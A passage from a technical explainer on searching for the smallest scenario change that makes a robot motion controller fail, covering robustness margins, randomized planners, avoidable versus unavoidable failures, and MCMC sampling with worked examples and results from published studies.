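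Moving the obstacle by less than 7 centimetres could still cause a collision, because the controller reacts to the obstacle and even a small shift can change the robot's whole route. If the robot repeated the same trajectory regardless, its clearance would shrink by no more than the obstacle moved. Robustness measures how much the motion can change before it counts as a failure, and a search uses it to look for the smallest change of scenario that causes one.

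Robustness in this form also ignores how close the robot came to the deadline. With a 10-second deadline, a robot that reaches the centre of the goal after 4 seconds gets the same value as one that reaches it after 9.9 seconds. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) therefore distinguishes space robustness from temporal robustness, which measures how much delay a rollout can absorb. In this example, temporal robustness is 6 seconds for the first robot and 0.1 seconds for the second.

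Robustness values close to zero need some caution because a simulator only approximates the true motion. Abbas and colleagues explain that the computed robustness does not show whether the requirement holds when it is within a band around zero, and that the width of this band is often unknown. If simulated positions are accurate to 5 millimetres, a computed clearance of 1 or −1 millimetre falls inside the band.

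### When the margin misleads the search

A search that minimises a poorly chosen margin can lower it without bringing the controller any closer to failure. Zhou and colleagues, for example, measure obstacle clearance as an average along the path. Suppose one robot passes 1 centimetre from an obstacle for 5% of its route and stays 40 centimetres away for the rest, while another stays 20 centimetres away throughout. Their averages are about 38 and 20 centimetres, so a search that minimises the average would select the second robot's scenario, although the first robot nearly crashed. When Zhou and colleagues sampled scenarios with low average clearance for the dynamical-system controller, obstacles clustered around the start and the target, and the mean clearance fell from 0.309 to 0.229 units. Average clearance is a good measure of how cramped a route is, but a tester looking for collisions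 needs the minimum clearance.

Mixing units distorts margins, as it does distances, and Zhang and colleagues call this the *scale problem*. In their example, a car must be going faster than 20 km/h whenever its engine exceeds 4,000 revolutions per minute. The margin at each moment is the larger of two numbers, 4,000 minus the engine speed and the car's speed minus 20, so the engine term can completely hide the speed term.

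The same thing happens when a robot's margin is the smaller of its clearance in metres and its time left in seconds. With 0.12 metres of clearance and 3 seconds left, the margin is 0.12, and time left has no effect until it drops below 0.12 seconds, so the search will mostly look for collisions. If the tester switches to millimetres, the values become 120 and 3, the margin is 3, and the search will mostly look for timeouts. The same rollouts count as failures in either unit, but the search can find different ones.

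One remedy is to divide each quantity by an amount the tester considers comfortable, such as 10 centimetres and 2 seconds, which gives 1.2 and 1.5 here. Zhang and colleagues avoid combining the numbers by using an algorithm that works on one requirement at a time. It chooses between requirements as a gambler chooses between slot machines, favouring the one whose margin has recently fallen furthest relative to its own scale. In their experiments, changing the units made almost no difference to this algorithm. It also did better than Breach, an established falsification tool, on benchmarks where scale mattered little.

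### Controllers that do not always do the same thing

Abbas and colleagues assume that the same input always produces the same trajectory. An RRT planner violates this assumption and also makes "failure" harder to define. If a path with some clearance exists, the planner eventually finds one, so it can fail only by exceeding a budget of time or iterations or by returning a path that is too poor to use. Kleinbort and colleagues note that RRT provably does not converge to the best path, so more iterations don't fix poor paths. The tester therefore needs an explicit limit, such as counting a path more than twice as long as a reference path as a failure.

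For the budget, Kleinbort and colleagues prove that the probability of not having found a path after k iterations is at most a·e^(−bk), where a and b are positive constants that depend on the problem. Their proof covers a valid path with a chain of small balls and bounds the probability that random samples have not yet landed in each ball in turn. The path's clearance limits the size of the balls. When no other limit is tighter, halving the clearance doubles the number of balls and divides the chance of hitting each one by 4 for a point robot in the plane and by 128 for an arm with seven joints. The bound on the expected number of samples therefore rises by a factor of 8 for the point robot and 256 for the arm.

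A real planner usually needs far fewer samples than such a bound allows, but the argument explains why a planner's failure rate can climb well before a gap closes. There may be no single obstacle position at which the planner begins to fail, and a smaller budget moves the nearest failure closer to the nominal scenario. A published result should include the budget, preferably in iterations, because the number of iterations per second depends on the computer.

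The simplest way to handle the randomness is to *fix the seed*, so that each scenario has one outcome and the search can treat the planner as deterministic. Matched seeds also make it easier to compare a changed scenario with the nominal one, as RoboCasa-Shift does for learned policies. But the nearest failure then depends on the seed. One seed may give the planner a sample in the middle of a narrow gap, while with another seed a thousand samples may all miss the gap. The planner and the simulator should also have separate random-number generators. If they share one, moving an obstacle can change how many numbers the planner uses, which changes the simulator's noise afterwards.

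Zhou and colleagues instead *search over the scenario and the randomness together*. They list all the planner's random configurations, including those that led nowhere. The scenario and the list together determine the path. Nobody knows in advance how many configurations the planner will need, so the list starts empty, and the software adds an entry only when the planner has used up the existing ones. If the planner needs 12 configurations in the first scenario, the list has 12 entries. The search then slightly changes the obstacles and every entry in the list. If the planner now needs 15 configurations, the software draws three more. The search then accepts or rejects the new obstacles and list as a pair.

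This is an elegant way to study typical behaviour, but a search for the nearest failure may find an unlucky list instead of a weak scenario, because it can stay at the nominal scenario and change the list until the planner times out. A correct sampler reduces this risk, because in the long run it visits each scenario in proportion to its closeness score multiplied by its failure probability. Suppose the closeness score is exp(−d²/2), and the planner fails in 0.1% of runs at the nominal scenario and in 60% of runs at a scenario with d = 2. The sampler then visits the region around the second scenario about 80 times as often as an equally large region around the nominal one. But a tester who picks the failing rollout with the smallest deviation may still pick an unlucky list at the nominal scenario, a mistake that rerunning each candidate with fresh samples would reveal.

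The third approach is to *require a failure rate above a threshold*, such as one half, before a scenario counts as failing. This matches what people usually mean by a weak scenario, but the tester can only estimate the rate. If 12 of 20 rollouts fail, the observed rate is 60%, but the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for the true rate given such counts, runs from about 39% to 78%. Twelve failures are therefore not enough to establish a rate above one half. For the whole interval to lie above 50%, the tester would need 15 failures in 20 rollouts, or 60 in 100.

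At 20 rollouts per scenario, a search of 10,000 steps takes 200,000 rollouts, so it makes sense to use a few per scenario during the search and many more on the best candidates. The candidates' failure rates have to be estimated from the later rollouts alone, because the search tends to pick scenarios that failed often by chance. If it tries 100 scenarios that each have a true failure rate of 40%, about six of them will show 12 or more failures in 20 rollouts, and those are the ones it is likely to report.

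The failure-rate threshold should depend on how the robot will be used. A planner that fails half the time may be acceptable if it can try three times, since three independent attempts all fail in only 12.5% of cases. For a robot that has to move immediately, a failure rate of 1% may be too high.

### Failures that no controller could avoid

If an obstacle moves into a doorway and blocks the only route, the robot fails, but this is no evidence against its controller. Unless the search for the smallest change that causes failure checks for such cases, it may return an impossible task.

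Sometimes the geometry guarantees that a clear route exists. In the arena of Zhou and colleagues, fifteen points define the obstacles. Each point contributes an amount that falls with distance, and a location is part of an obstacle if the contributions there add up to more than 0.9. The points have to stay at least 0.5 units from the arena's edge, so the total along a route 0.1 units inside the edge can never exceed about 0.27, even if all fifteen are as close as the rules allow. A point robot can therefore always go round the outside, and the imitation-learned policy is at fault whenever it gets stuck.

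In most other settings, the tester can run a *reference planner* on the same scenario with a generous computing budget. If the planner finds a path, the task has a geometric solution; otherwise, the result is inconclusive. *Motion Planning (In)feasibility Detection using a Prior Roadmap* (2023) calls sampling-based planners "semi-decidable" because they have no rule for when to stop if no path exists. A failed search is somewhat more informative when the planner places its samples in a regular pattern. According to *Scaling Motion Planning Infeasibility Proofs* (2024), it means that either there is no path or every path leads through a narrow passage.

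Proving that no path exists is much harder. Rath, Jindal and Thomas (2026), in *Towards Kinematic Actionable Infeasibility Detection in Motion Planning*, trace the surfaces, in the space of joint angles, where the arm would just touch an obstacle. Their program then tests whether these surfaces separate the start from the goal. This takes seconds for robots with four joints and up to four minutes for five. The answer depends on the resolution, because a coarse trace is faster but can miss a narrow passage. The program also identifies which obstacles block the path, which helps a tester who has moved several objects at once. In an example with a two-joint arm, two round obstacles are responsible, and removing either one opens a path. *An Incremental Sampling and Segmentation-Based Approach for Motion Planning Infeasibility* (2025) describes an earlier approach that learns a separating surface.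 That approach has also been demonstrated only for robots with up to five joints. Zhou and colleagues test a seven-joint arm, which has more joints than either method has been shown to handle.

The controller's own error messages can help identify the cause of a failure. *A GP-based Robust Motion Planning Framework for Agile Autonomous Robot Navigation* (2024) describes a planner that first looks for a corridor to the goal and then computes a trajectory along it. If the second stage fails, the planner is probably at fault, because a rough path exists but the numerical solver could not use it. If the first stage fails, the goal may lie inside an obstacle, or the planner's settings may be poor.

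A reference planner's success doesn't prove that the controller could have done better, because the planner may have a complete map while the controller has sixteen distance readings and no memory. The planner may also ignore limits on speed and acceleration. A reference with the same sensors and motors is fairer for judging a particular policy, while one with the full map is appropriate for judging the whole robot, including the choice of sensors. The tester can report two distances, one to the nearest scenario where the controller fails and one to the nearest where the reference fails too. If these are 4 and 15 centimetres, there is room for a better controller, but if both are 4 centimetres, the remedy is probably to change the layout.

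### The study of avoidable planner failures

*Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2020) applies this kind of check to a planner that controls a car's speed at an intersection with two other vehicles. In one scene, an oncoming car turns right across the controlled car's path, and in the other, a car crosses from the side. The other vehicles follow policies learned by reinforcement learning. One set of 50 policies drives alike, and another set of 50 drives in diverse ways. Running each policy from 300 starting layouts gives 15,000 simulations for each scene and policy set.

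After a collision, the method rewinds the simulation by 2 seconds, a figure based on human reaction time. It then tries up to 100 other combinations of the planner's three settings, with the other vehicles reacting to each new run instead of repeating their earlier movements. If one combination avoids the collision, the method counts the failure as specific to the planner. If none does, a "greedy-safe" policy takes over. At each step, this policy considers 30 random actions and chooses the one with the lowest estimated risk of a later collision. A neural network trained on simulations of a car that acts at random estimates this risk. If the policy also crashes, the method classifies the collision as unavoidable.

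| Scene | Other drivers | Collisions | Avoided with other settings | Avoided only by the safe policy | Not avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right turn | Similar | 100 | 52 | 20 | 28 |
| Right turn | Diverse | 153 | 75 | 63 | 15 |
| Crossing | Similar | 23 | 12 | 0 | 11 |
| Crossing | Diverse | 235 | 102 | 53 | 80 |

Of the 511 collisions, 134 (26%) are in the last column. Some of these happened because another car left its lane and drove straight at the tested car. A tester who skipped the check would have spent about a quarter of the debugging effort on these 134 collisions.

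However, "unavoidable" is too strong a word for that column. It means that neither 100 trials nor one imperfect policy produced a way to avoid the collision within 2 seconds. Two seconds is just long enough for this car to brake to a halt from its top speed of 2 metres per second. The column would therefore also include a collision that the planner had made inevitable 5 seconds earlier. The "avoidable" columns have the opposite weakness, because the new settings only had to prevent one collision, with hindsight. In one case, the car in front stopped suddenly at a corner. The tested car braked, then accelerated again and hit it, because the planner was considering too narrow an angle ahead. A wider angle should have prevented this crash, but Nishiyama and colleagues warn that it could affect the planner's behaviour elsewhere.

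Nishiyama and colleagues also measured near misses by the *time to collision*, the time until two vehicles would hit each other if they continued as they were. In many of the near misses they replayed, the tested car was already yielding to a driver who turned without slowing down. A search that used time to collision as its failure margin would tend to find such scenarios, even though the planner was behaving safely. Nishiyama and colleagues consider their avoidability check unsuitable for near misses, because a planner that is already driving safely does not always need to avoid them.

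## Running a Markov chain Monte Carlo search for the nearest failure

A tester who has chosen a distance and a failure margin can use both to guide a random walk. An early version of the walk used only the margin and searched for any failure, however far from the nominal scenario. A search for the nearest failure uses the same method but also favors small deviations.

### Walking towards any failure

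Nghiem, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2010), in *Monte-Carlo techniques for falsification of temporal properties of non-linear hybrid systems*, proposed a random walk over a system's inputs, guided by robustness. Abbas and colleagues extended the method and described the full algorithm. At each step, the walk proposes a new scenario and simulates it. If the robustness falls, the walk moves to the new scenario. If it rises from f to f′, the walk moves with probability exp(−β(f′ − f)), where β is positive. With robustness in centimetres, the walk accepts a rise from 5 to 7 with probability 0.37 if β is 0.5, and 0.02 if β is 2. The search stops as soon as the robustness drops below a threshold, normally zero.

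A large β makes the walk behave almost like plain hill-climbing, so it can get trapped in a scenario whose neighbours all have higher robustness. Abbas and colleagues therefore adjust β during the run so that the walk accepts about as many proposals as it rejects. The visited scenarios are then no longer a sample from one fixed distribution, but that hardly matters because the search ends at the first failure.

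Abbas and colleagues generate proposals with *hit-and-run*, which keeps every scenario within the tester's limits. It picks a random direction, works out how far the scenario can move each way along that line, and draws a point between the two ends. Suppose an obstacle point in the navigation arena is at (0.5, 0), both coordinates must stay between −0.7 and 0.7, and the random direction is (0.6, 0.8). The point can move 0.33 units forwards before the first coordinate reaches its limit, and 0.875 units backwards before the second does. Hit-and-run works poorly when the allowed region is very narrow, because most directions then leave almost no room to move.

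Abbas and colleagues compared the walk with uniform random sampling on a simulated car transmission and a delta-sigma modulator, a circuit that turns analogue signals into digital ones. Each method had 100 runs of up to 1,000 simulations. The table shows how many runs found a failure:

| Test | Random walk | Uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission, easy to falsify | 97 | 100 |
| Transmission, harder to falsify | 51 | 0 |
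| Modulator, inputs within ±0.45 | 84 | 81 |
| Modulator, inputs within ±0.40 | 58 | 40 |
| Modulator, inputs within ±0.35 | 21 | 1 |

Uniform sampling did slightly better on the easiest test, probably because independent draws cannot get stuck. The walk's advantage grew as failures became rarer, but neither method found a failure for two other transmission requirements.

The walk doesn't take the nominal scenario into account, so the first failure it meets, which is the one it reports, may be far from nominal. Letting the walk continue would not help, because it would keep lowering the margin. If the margin is 20 centimetres minus an obstacle's shift, for example, the walk would push the obstacle as far as the limits allow.

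### Sampling for a chosen behaviour

Zhou and colleagues wanted a sample of typical scenarios in which a controller shows some behaviour, such as a jerky motion. They took the central idea from *Bayes-TrEx* (Booth, Zhou and colleagues, 2020), a method for finding images on which a classifier has a chosen confidence. For example, a tester might want images that the classifier rates as exactly 50% likely to show a corgi and 50% likely to show a loaf of bread. Such images are so rare that a random walk would almost never land on one.

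Booth and colleagues therefore give partial credit to near misses. In *matching mode*, Zhou and colleagues apply the same relaxation, the bell curve mentioned earlier, to a behaviour b with a target value b*:

score = prior density × exp(−(b − b*)² / (2σ²)).

The width σ determines how much weight a near miss receives. If σ is tiny, the walk has little guidance, and if it is very large, the samples look much like the prior. Booth and colleagues use σ = 0.05 in all their experiments. That is workable for confidences, which lie between 0 and 1, but for a path length, a width of 0.05 would be 100 times larger in metres than in centimetres.

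Zhou and colleagues instead ask the tester for a *volume* α, roughly the fraction of ordinary rollouts that should count as showing the behaviour. They choose σ so that this fraction falls within √3 σ of the target. The factor √3 comes from replacing the bell curve with a flat window of the same standard deviation. Suppose the tester wants paths that deviate as little as possible from a straight line, sets α to 0.05 and runs 1,000 random scenarios. If the 50th smallest deviation is 0.26 units, then σ = 0.26/√3 = 0.15. Changing the units changes σ by the same factor, so the sampler still draws the same scenarios.

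Some behaviours have no natural target value, because the tester simply wants as much of them as possible. For these, Zhou and colleagues provide a *maximal mode*. It subtracts the average behaviour, divides by the standard deviation to get b₀, and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−b₀)).

The target is then s = 1, with a bell curve around it as before. Suppose the behaviour follows a normal distribution and α is 0.1, which gives σ = 0.125. Relative to a perfect match, an average rollout scores 0.0004, one that is two standard deviations above average scores 0.64, and one that is three above scores 0.93. The most extreme rollouts therefore score only a little more than very strong ones, which prevents a single outlier scenario from dominating the sample.

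Neither mode ranks scenarios by how close they are to nominal. Zhou and colleagues use flat priors, so only the behaviour affects the score. If the behaviour were "the robot gets stuck", a layout with one point 3 centimetres out of place would score the same as one with all fifteen points rearranged. But the framework accepts other priors, which makes a nearest-failure version possible.

### The algorithm step by step

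Zhou and colleagues draw their samples with *Metropolis–Hastings*, the general form of the accept-or-reject walk. It works with any score that the tester can compute:

1. Choose a starting scenario, run the controller in it and compute the score.
2. Propose a new scenario by making a random change to the current one.
3. Run the controller in the new scenario and compute its score.
4. Compute the acceptance ratio, a = (new score × density of proposing the way back) / (current score × density of proposing the way there).
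5. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is below a, move to the new scenario. Otherwise, stay.
6. Record the current scenario, even if the walk has just stayed there, and return to step 2.

At the end, the tester discards the early part of the record, the *burn-in*, because it still depends on the starting point. Keeping only, say, every tenth scenario makes neighbouring entries less alike. Each step requires one new rollout, because the current scenario's score is already known.

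The two proposal densities cancel if a move and its reverse are equally likely, as with plain Gaussian steps, but not when the steps are cut off near a limit. In the arena, Zhou and colleagues draw each new coordinate from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1, cut off at −0.7 and 0.7. From 0.65, about 31% of the Gaussian lies beyond the limit, so the cutoff makes each remaining value more likely. From 0.5, only 2% lies beyond it. The walk is therefore more likely to propose moving from 0.65 to 0.5 than from 0.5 to 0.65. If both layouts have the same score, the correction reduces the acceptance probability for the inward move to 0.71. Without the correction, the sample would contain too few layouts with points near the limits.

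Zhou and colleagues ran 10,000 steps per search and discarded the first 5,000. This generally took one to three hours on a desktop computer with one graphics card.

### Adding a preference for small deviations

The nearest-failure search below is a construction from these parts, not an algorithm from any of the papers above. It gives each scenario the target density

exp(−β d² / 2) if the controller fails, and 0 if it succeeds,

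where d is the distance from the nominal scenario. This β multiplies the squared deviation. The β of Abbas and colleagues multiplies the failure margin instead, and the reliability index that engineers write with the same letter is a distance.

With symmetric proposals, the walk rejects every success, accepts every failure closer to nominal than the current one, and accepts a more distant failure with probability exp(−β(d′² − d²)/2), where d is the current distance and d′ is the new one. If the tester measures distance in units of expected variation, β = 1 gives the Gaussian prior restricted to failures. A larger β is equivalent to dividing every standard deviation in that prior by √β, so the walk stays closer to the nearest failure.

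The tester raises β during the run, a form of *simulated annealing*, which Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi published in 1983. *Stochastic optimization on continuous domains with finite-time guarantees* (2009) uses Markov chain Monte Carlo this way to optimise over continuous variables. A simple schedule has eight stages of 1,000 rollouts, with β doubling at each stage from 1 to 128. Each later stage starts from the last scenario of the previous one. While β is changing, the walk is an optimiser, so the tester shouldn't use the combined record to estimate how common different failures are.

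Lipkis and Agogino (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling*, apply a closely related method to sequences of disturbances, such as gusts of wind. Their walk also rejects every sequence that does not cause a failure, and accepts the rest with a probability set by the ratio of prior densities. With Gaussian disturbances centred on zero, this is the construction above with β = 1. They do not raise β, because they want a representative sample of failures and an estimate of the probability of failure.

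### A worked example

This example uses the obstacle and target from the earlier comparison of controllers, with spreads of 0.1 metres and 0.035 metres, and a new controller. Let z₁ be the obstacle's shift towards the robot and z₂ the target's rise, each divided by its spread, so that d² = z₁² + z₂². The controller fails if z₁ is at least 2 (the obstacle moves 20 centimetres or more) or if z₂ is at most −3 (the target drops by at least 10.5 centimetres). The nearest failure is therefore (2, 0), at distance 2, but the search starts without this information.

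Say the walk is at (2.2, 0.3), where d² = 4.93. These are three possible proposals:

- (2.1, 0.2) is a failure with d² = 4.45. It is closer, so the walk accepts it.
- (1.9, 0.1) is closer still, but the controller succeeds there, so the walk rejects it.
- (2.6, 0.1) is a failure with d² = 6.77. The acceptance probability is exp(−0.92β), which is 0.40 at β = 1 and about 0.0001 at β = 10.

At β = 1, the walk often wanders away from the failure boundary, and z₁ averages 2.37 among the failures with z₁ ≥ 2, compared with 2.05 at β = 10. These averages correspond to obstacle shifts of 23.7 and 20.5 centimetres, and the true minimum is 20 centimetres.

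### Typical failures are not near failures

The gap is much larger when the scenario has more quantities. Suppose there are 30 scaled quantities, and the controller fails exactly when z₁ is at least 2, whatever the values of the other 29. The nearest failure has those 29 at zero, so its distance is still 2. But in a sample drawn at β = 1, each of the 29 typically lies about one spread from nominal, and together they contribute a distance of about √29 ≈ 5.4 at right angles to z₁. A typical failing sample therefore lies about 5.9 from nominal, nearly three times as far as the nearest failure.

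The table gives the typical distance, calculated as the root mean square, for the failure region z₁ ≥ 2:

| β | Average z₁ | Typical distance, 2 quantities | Typical distance, 30 quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.37 | 2.60 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 2.05 | 2.07 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 2.005 | 2.01 | 2.1 |

Drawing more samples at β = 1 helps little. The closest of 10,000 independent failing samples would typically lie about 3.7 from nominal, because nearly all the volume is farther out and a sampler that works correctly draws most of its samples there. A tester who reported 3.7 as the controller's tolerance would overstate it by 85%.

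The gap between a typical failure and the nearest one is small when there are few quantities and failures are remote. In one example from Lipkis and Agogino, a drone that can no longer correct its altitude meets random vertical gusts over five time steps, each with a standard deviation of 1 metre. It fails if it ends up more than 15 metres too low. The smallest sufficient disturbance pushes it down 3 metres at every step, which is a distance of 6.7 standard deviations. A typical failing sequence is at about 7.1, so even a sample at β = 1 gives a fair idea of the nearest failure.

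The tester can remove unnecessary deviations from the best sample instead of relying on a high β alone. One way is to return each quantity to its nominal value in turn and leave it there if the controller still fails. In the example with 30 quantities, 29 rollouts remove all the irrelevant deviations, and a few more along z₁ find the boundary. This works so well because the other quantities have no effect. When several quantities have to change together to cause a failure, the result can depend on the order in which the tester resets them.

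### What goes wrong with a soft penalty

If the walk rejects every success, it has to start from a failure. To avoid this, a tester might use the relaxation of Zhou and colleagues, which gives some probability density to scenarios that almost fail. In the worked example, a soft penalty with width σ multiplies the density of a success by exp(−(2 − z₁)² / (2σ²)). The walk can then start at the nominal scenario and move towards failure.

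However, the pull towards nominal competes with the penalty. Setting the derivative of the combined density to zero shows that it peaks at

z₁ = 2 / (1 + βσ²).

With σ = 0.5 and β = 1, the peak is at z₁ = 1.6, where the controller succeeds. If we consider only the failures at z₁ ≥ 2 and the soft edge next to them, about 76% of the samples would be successes. Raising β with σ fixed makes this worse. At β = 10, the peak moves to z₁ = 0.57, less than a third of the way to the failure boundary.

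The width therefore has to shrink as β grows. To keep the peak within 0.05 of the boundary, βσ² must be no more than about 0.025, so the width can be at most about 0.05 at β = 10 and 0.016 at β = 100. It is simpler to use the soft penalty only to find a first failure, then switch to the hard rule before raising β. With either approach, the tester should report only scenarios in which the controller actually failed.

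### Random planners need extra care

Raising β can also give a wrong result when the search varies an RRT planner's random configurations together with the scenario. In the earlier example, the planner fails in 0.1% of runs at the nominal scenario and in 60% of runs at distance 2. At β = 1, the sampler favours the scenario at distance 2 by a factor of about 80. This advantage disappears at β = 3.2, and at β = 10 the sampler favours the nominal scenario by a factor of about 800,000. The search would then settle at distance zero and report an unlucky run as the nearest failure.

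The tester can prevent this with either of the remedies described earlier, a fixed seed or a minimum failure rate.

### Choosing the step size

If the steps are too small, the walk accepts most proposals but moves very slowly, and if they are too large, it rejects nearly all proposals. For many smooth densities with a large number of quantities, the best compromise is a step size at which the walk accepts about 23.4% of proposals. *Optimal scaling of the random walk Metropolis on elliptically symmetric unimodal targets* (2009) confirms this rule for a further class of densities and identifies cases where it fails, including densities that are far wider in some directions than in others.

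A nearest-failure search creates such a density. At β = 1, the failures in the worked example lie about 0.37 beyond the failure boundary on average and have a spread of 1 along it. At β = 100, these figures are 0.005 and 0.1, so the target is now a thin layer against the boundary. A step size that worked well at the start would now almost always overshoot this layer. The tester therefore has to reduce the steps at each stage, and ideally make them smaller across the boundary than along it.

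The failure boundary also cuts the density off abruptly. Neal, Roberts and Yuen (2012), in *Optimal scaling of random walk Metropolis algorithms with discontinuous target densities*, analyse such cut-offs for n independent quantities that each lie between 0 and 1, with a cut-off at both ends. The best acceptance rate falls to 13.5%. The best step size shrinks in proportion to 1/n, instead of 1/√n for smooth densities, so the number of steps needed to explore the density grows in proportion to n² instead of n.

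These results don't transfer directly to a single failure boundary, which has a different shape from a cube with edges in every direction. Neal and colleagues mention that the best acceptance rate is again 23.4% for densities confined by a sphere. A rate between 10% and 25% is a reasonable aim, but the tester should also check that the walk is moving.

Neal and colleagues also find that changing all the quantities at once can be about ten times slower than changing a few at a time. In a robot test, this suggests moving one obstacle per proposal. Each proposal still needs a complete rollout, but the obstacle can move farther before rejection becomes almost certain.

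Zhou and colleagues move all thirty coordinates at once, each with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres if one unit is a metre. Steps that large suit a survey of a wide range of layouts. Near a failure such as the 3-centimetre shift that closes a gap, they would skip most of what the tester wants to see, so steps of a centimetre or less would make more sense.

### Finding a failure to start from

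With the hard rule, the walk must start from a failing scenario. Lipkis and Agogino warn that it may also fail to converge if it starts too far from the most likely failures. They solve both problems by first training a reinforcement-learning agent to cause failures with the most likely disturbances it can find.

They demonstrate this on a simulated multirotor that has to hover inside a square. A sign error in its controller leaves diagonal strips where it makes no corrections, so gusts can push the multirotor out along them. The agent learned to exploit the strips in about 10,000 trials, and the random walk then ran for 10 million trials from there. The same number of plain Monte Carlo trials found no failures. The early part of the walk still showed some of the agent's lopsided behavior, which faded as the walk continued, so even a good starting point doesn't always remove the need for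 burn-in.

An easier way is to run a falsification search such as the one by Abbas and colleagues and use its failures as starting points. Another is *subset simulation*, which reaches rare failures through a series of less demanding thresholds. Zuev, Beck and Au (2011), in *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities*, describe it as an efficient way to estimate small failure probabilities when there are many uncertain quantities. The tester might run 1,000 scenarios from the prior and keep the 100 with the lowest failure margins. Short random walks from these generate 1,000 new scenarios with margins no higher than the highest among those 100. The tester repeats this, lowering the threshold each time, until the margin reaches zero.

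If each stage keeps one scenario in ten, a failure with probability one in a million takes about six stages, or a few thousand rollouts. Plain Monte Carlo needs a million rollouts on average to find one such failure. *Bayesian Updating and Uncertainty Quantification using Sequential Tempered MCMC* (2018) gives the general scaling: for a failure probability p, the number of samples grows with log(1/p) instead of 1/p. But if the failure margin has a misleading shape, the intermediate thresholds can lead the search to the wrong failure. Starting points from subset simulation should therefore come from several independent runs.

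### Separate groups of failures

In the worked example, the controller can fail because the obstacle is too close or because the target is too low. In a correct sample, about 6% of scenarios have a low target at β = 1, and about one in 100 billion do at β = 10. The proportion falls because the closest low-target failure is at distance 3, while the closest obstacle failure is at distance 2.

An actual walk may not reach these proportions. Suppose it starts at (0, −3), where only the target is too low. With small steps, it can reach the obstacle failures only through the corner at (2, −3), where both problems occur. At β = 1, the density at the corner is 14% of its starting value, so the walk can get through. At β = 10, it is two billionths of its starting value, so the walk will stay at distance 3 for any realistic number of steps. If the two groups of failures did not touch, a walk with small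 steps could not cross between them at any β.

Starting with a low β helps, but it can lead the walk to a group of failures that doesn't contain the nearest one. At β = 1, the sampler spends more time in groups with a large total weight, which may be large because the groups are wide. Suppose that one group covers everything beyond distance 3 in one direction. Another begins at distance 2 but requires five other quantities to stay within 0.1 of their nominal values. The wide group has about 18,500 times the weight of the narrow one at β = 1, but the narrow group has three times the weight of the wide one at β = 4. A walk that settles in the wide group early would therefore have to find the narrow one later, when its steps are smaller.

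The simplest remedy is to start many walks from failures of different kinds and compare where they finish. Occasional long jumps can also help if the tester knows roughly how far apart the groups are. In the arm-reaching task of Zhou and colleagues, the targets lie in two boxes 10 centimetres apart. The steps across the gap have a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, so the walk can jump between the boxes.

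*Parallel tempering* runs several walks with different values of β at once and swaps scenarios between them. *Sequential Design for the Efficient Estimation of Offshore Structure Failure Probability* (2025) uses it because walks on flatter versions of the density can travel between regions that would otherwise be cut off. Delecki and colleagues also run several chains to find different failures, and use gradients to guide each one.

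### Checking the walk

The usual first check is a *trace plot*, which shows some quantity at each step of the walk. For a nearest-failure search, the obvious quantity is d. At a fixed β, d should drop during burn-in and then fluctuate around a steady level. A long flat stretch means the walk is rejecting almost every proposed step, and a slow drift means it has not settled. Zhou and colleagues plot the sampled behaviour this way for three of their searches and conclude that 10,000 steps were more than enough.

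Consecutive scenarios are usually very similar, so 10,000 steps contain much less information than 10,000 independent draws. If the correlation between neighbouring scenarios is 0.98 and shrinks by the same factor with each further step, the whole run estimates an average only about as precisely as 100 independent samples would. A large β requires tiny steps, which can raise the correlation further.

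The plot of a single walk can look steady even when the walk is stuck in one group of failures, so walks from different starting points are a better test. When Zhou and colleagues noticed that their imitation-learned policy mostly passed obstacles on the left, they repeated the search from many independent starts to make sure the pattern was not an accident of one walk. For a nearest failure, the tester should compare the smallest distances and the scenarios themselves. If eight of ten walks end near (2, 0) and two end near (0, −3), the search has found a second way to fail. If all ten end in different places, the search needs more steps or a slower increase in β.

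There is no generally reliable rule for when to stop sampling. Booth and colleagues call this an open problem, because the best available tests need either a trusted reference sampler or a density with a convenient mathematical shape. They stopped after 500 or 2,000 samples, depending on how long each sample took. Most of their samples closely matched the requested confidence, but in one test with rendered scenes the average confidence was 0.89 against a target of 1, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Their sampler also never found a handwritten digit that the classifier considered equally likely to be a 0 or a 7. Such a digit may not exist among the images they could generate, or the sampler may have missed it. Similarly, if a search finds no failure within 3 centimetres, there may be none in that range, or the search may have missed it.

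## What sampling found in a navigation arena and an arm-reaching task

The best-documented use of MCMC on robot motion controllers is the RoCUS study by Zhou and colleagues, published in 2022 in the proceedings of the Conference on Robot Learning. According to their project page, the searches find instances of a chosen behaviour, and none looked for a nearest failure.

### The two tasks

In the arena, the point robot starts at (−1, −1) and has to reach (1, 1), moving at most 0.03 units in each direction per simulator step. In the second task, a seven-joint Franka Panda arm at the side of a table reaches for a target under a T-shaped divider with a space on each side. The arm's starting posture and the divider's position are fixed, so a scenario is defined by the target's three coordinates.

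Both tasks use an RRT planner and a dynamical-system controller. The third controller is an imitation-learned policy in the arena and a reinforcement-learned policy on the arm. For each 10,000-step search, Zhou and colleagues set the volume α to 0.1, so roughly a tenth of ordinary rollouts counted as showing the behaviour. To summarise the arena results, they compared the mean behaviour in 500 scenarios from the prior with the mean in 500 sampled scenarios:

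| Behaviour sought | Dynamical system | Imitation | RRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low straight-line deviation | 0.256 → 0.084 | 0.378 → 0.301 | 0.470 → 0.162 |
| Short path | 203 → 166 | 161 → 161 | 182 → 174 |
| Low jerk (× 10⁻⁴) | 18.4 → 14.6 | 6.95 → 3.19 | 4.24 → 2.79 |
| Low legibility | 0.819 → 0.650 | 0.877 → 0.784 | 0.798 → 0.669 |
| Low obstacle clearance | 0.309 → 0.229 | 0.262 → 0.218 | 0.312 → 0.241 |
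| High obstacle clearance | 0.309 → 0.611 | 0.262 → 0.387 | 0.312 → 0.442 |

*Jerk* is the rate at which acceleration changes. *Legibility* measures how easily an onlooker could guess the target from the motion. In the arena, it is the cosine of the angle between the robot's heading and the direction to the target, averaged along the path, so a robot that always heads straight for the target scores 1. The path lengths appear to be counts of simulator steps, since the arena is only 2.4 units wide.

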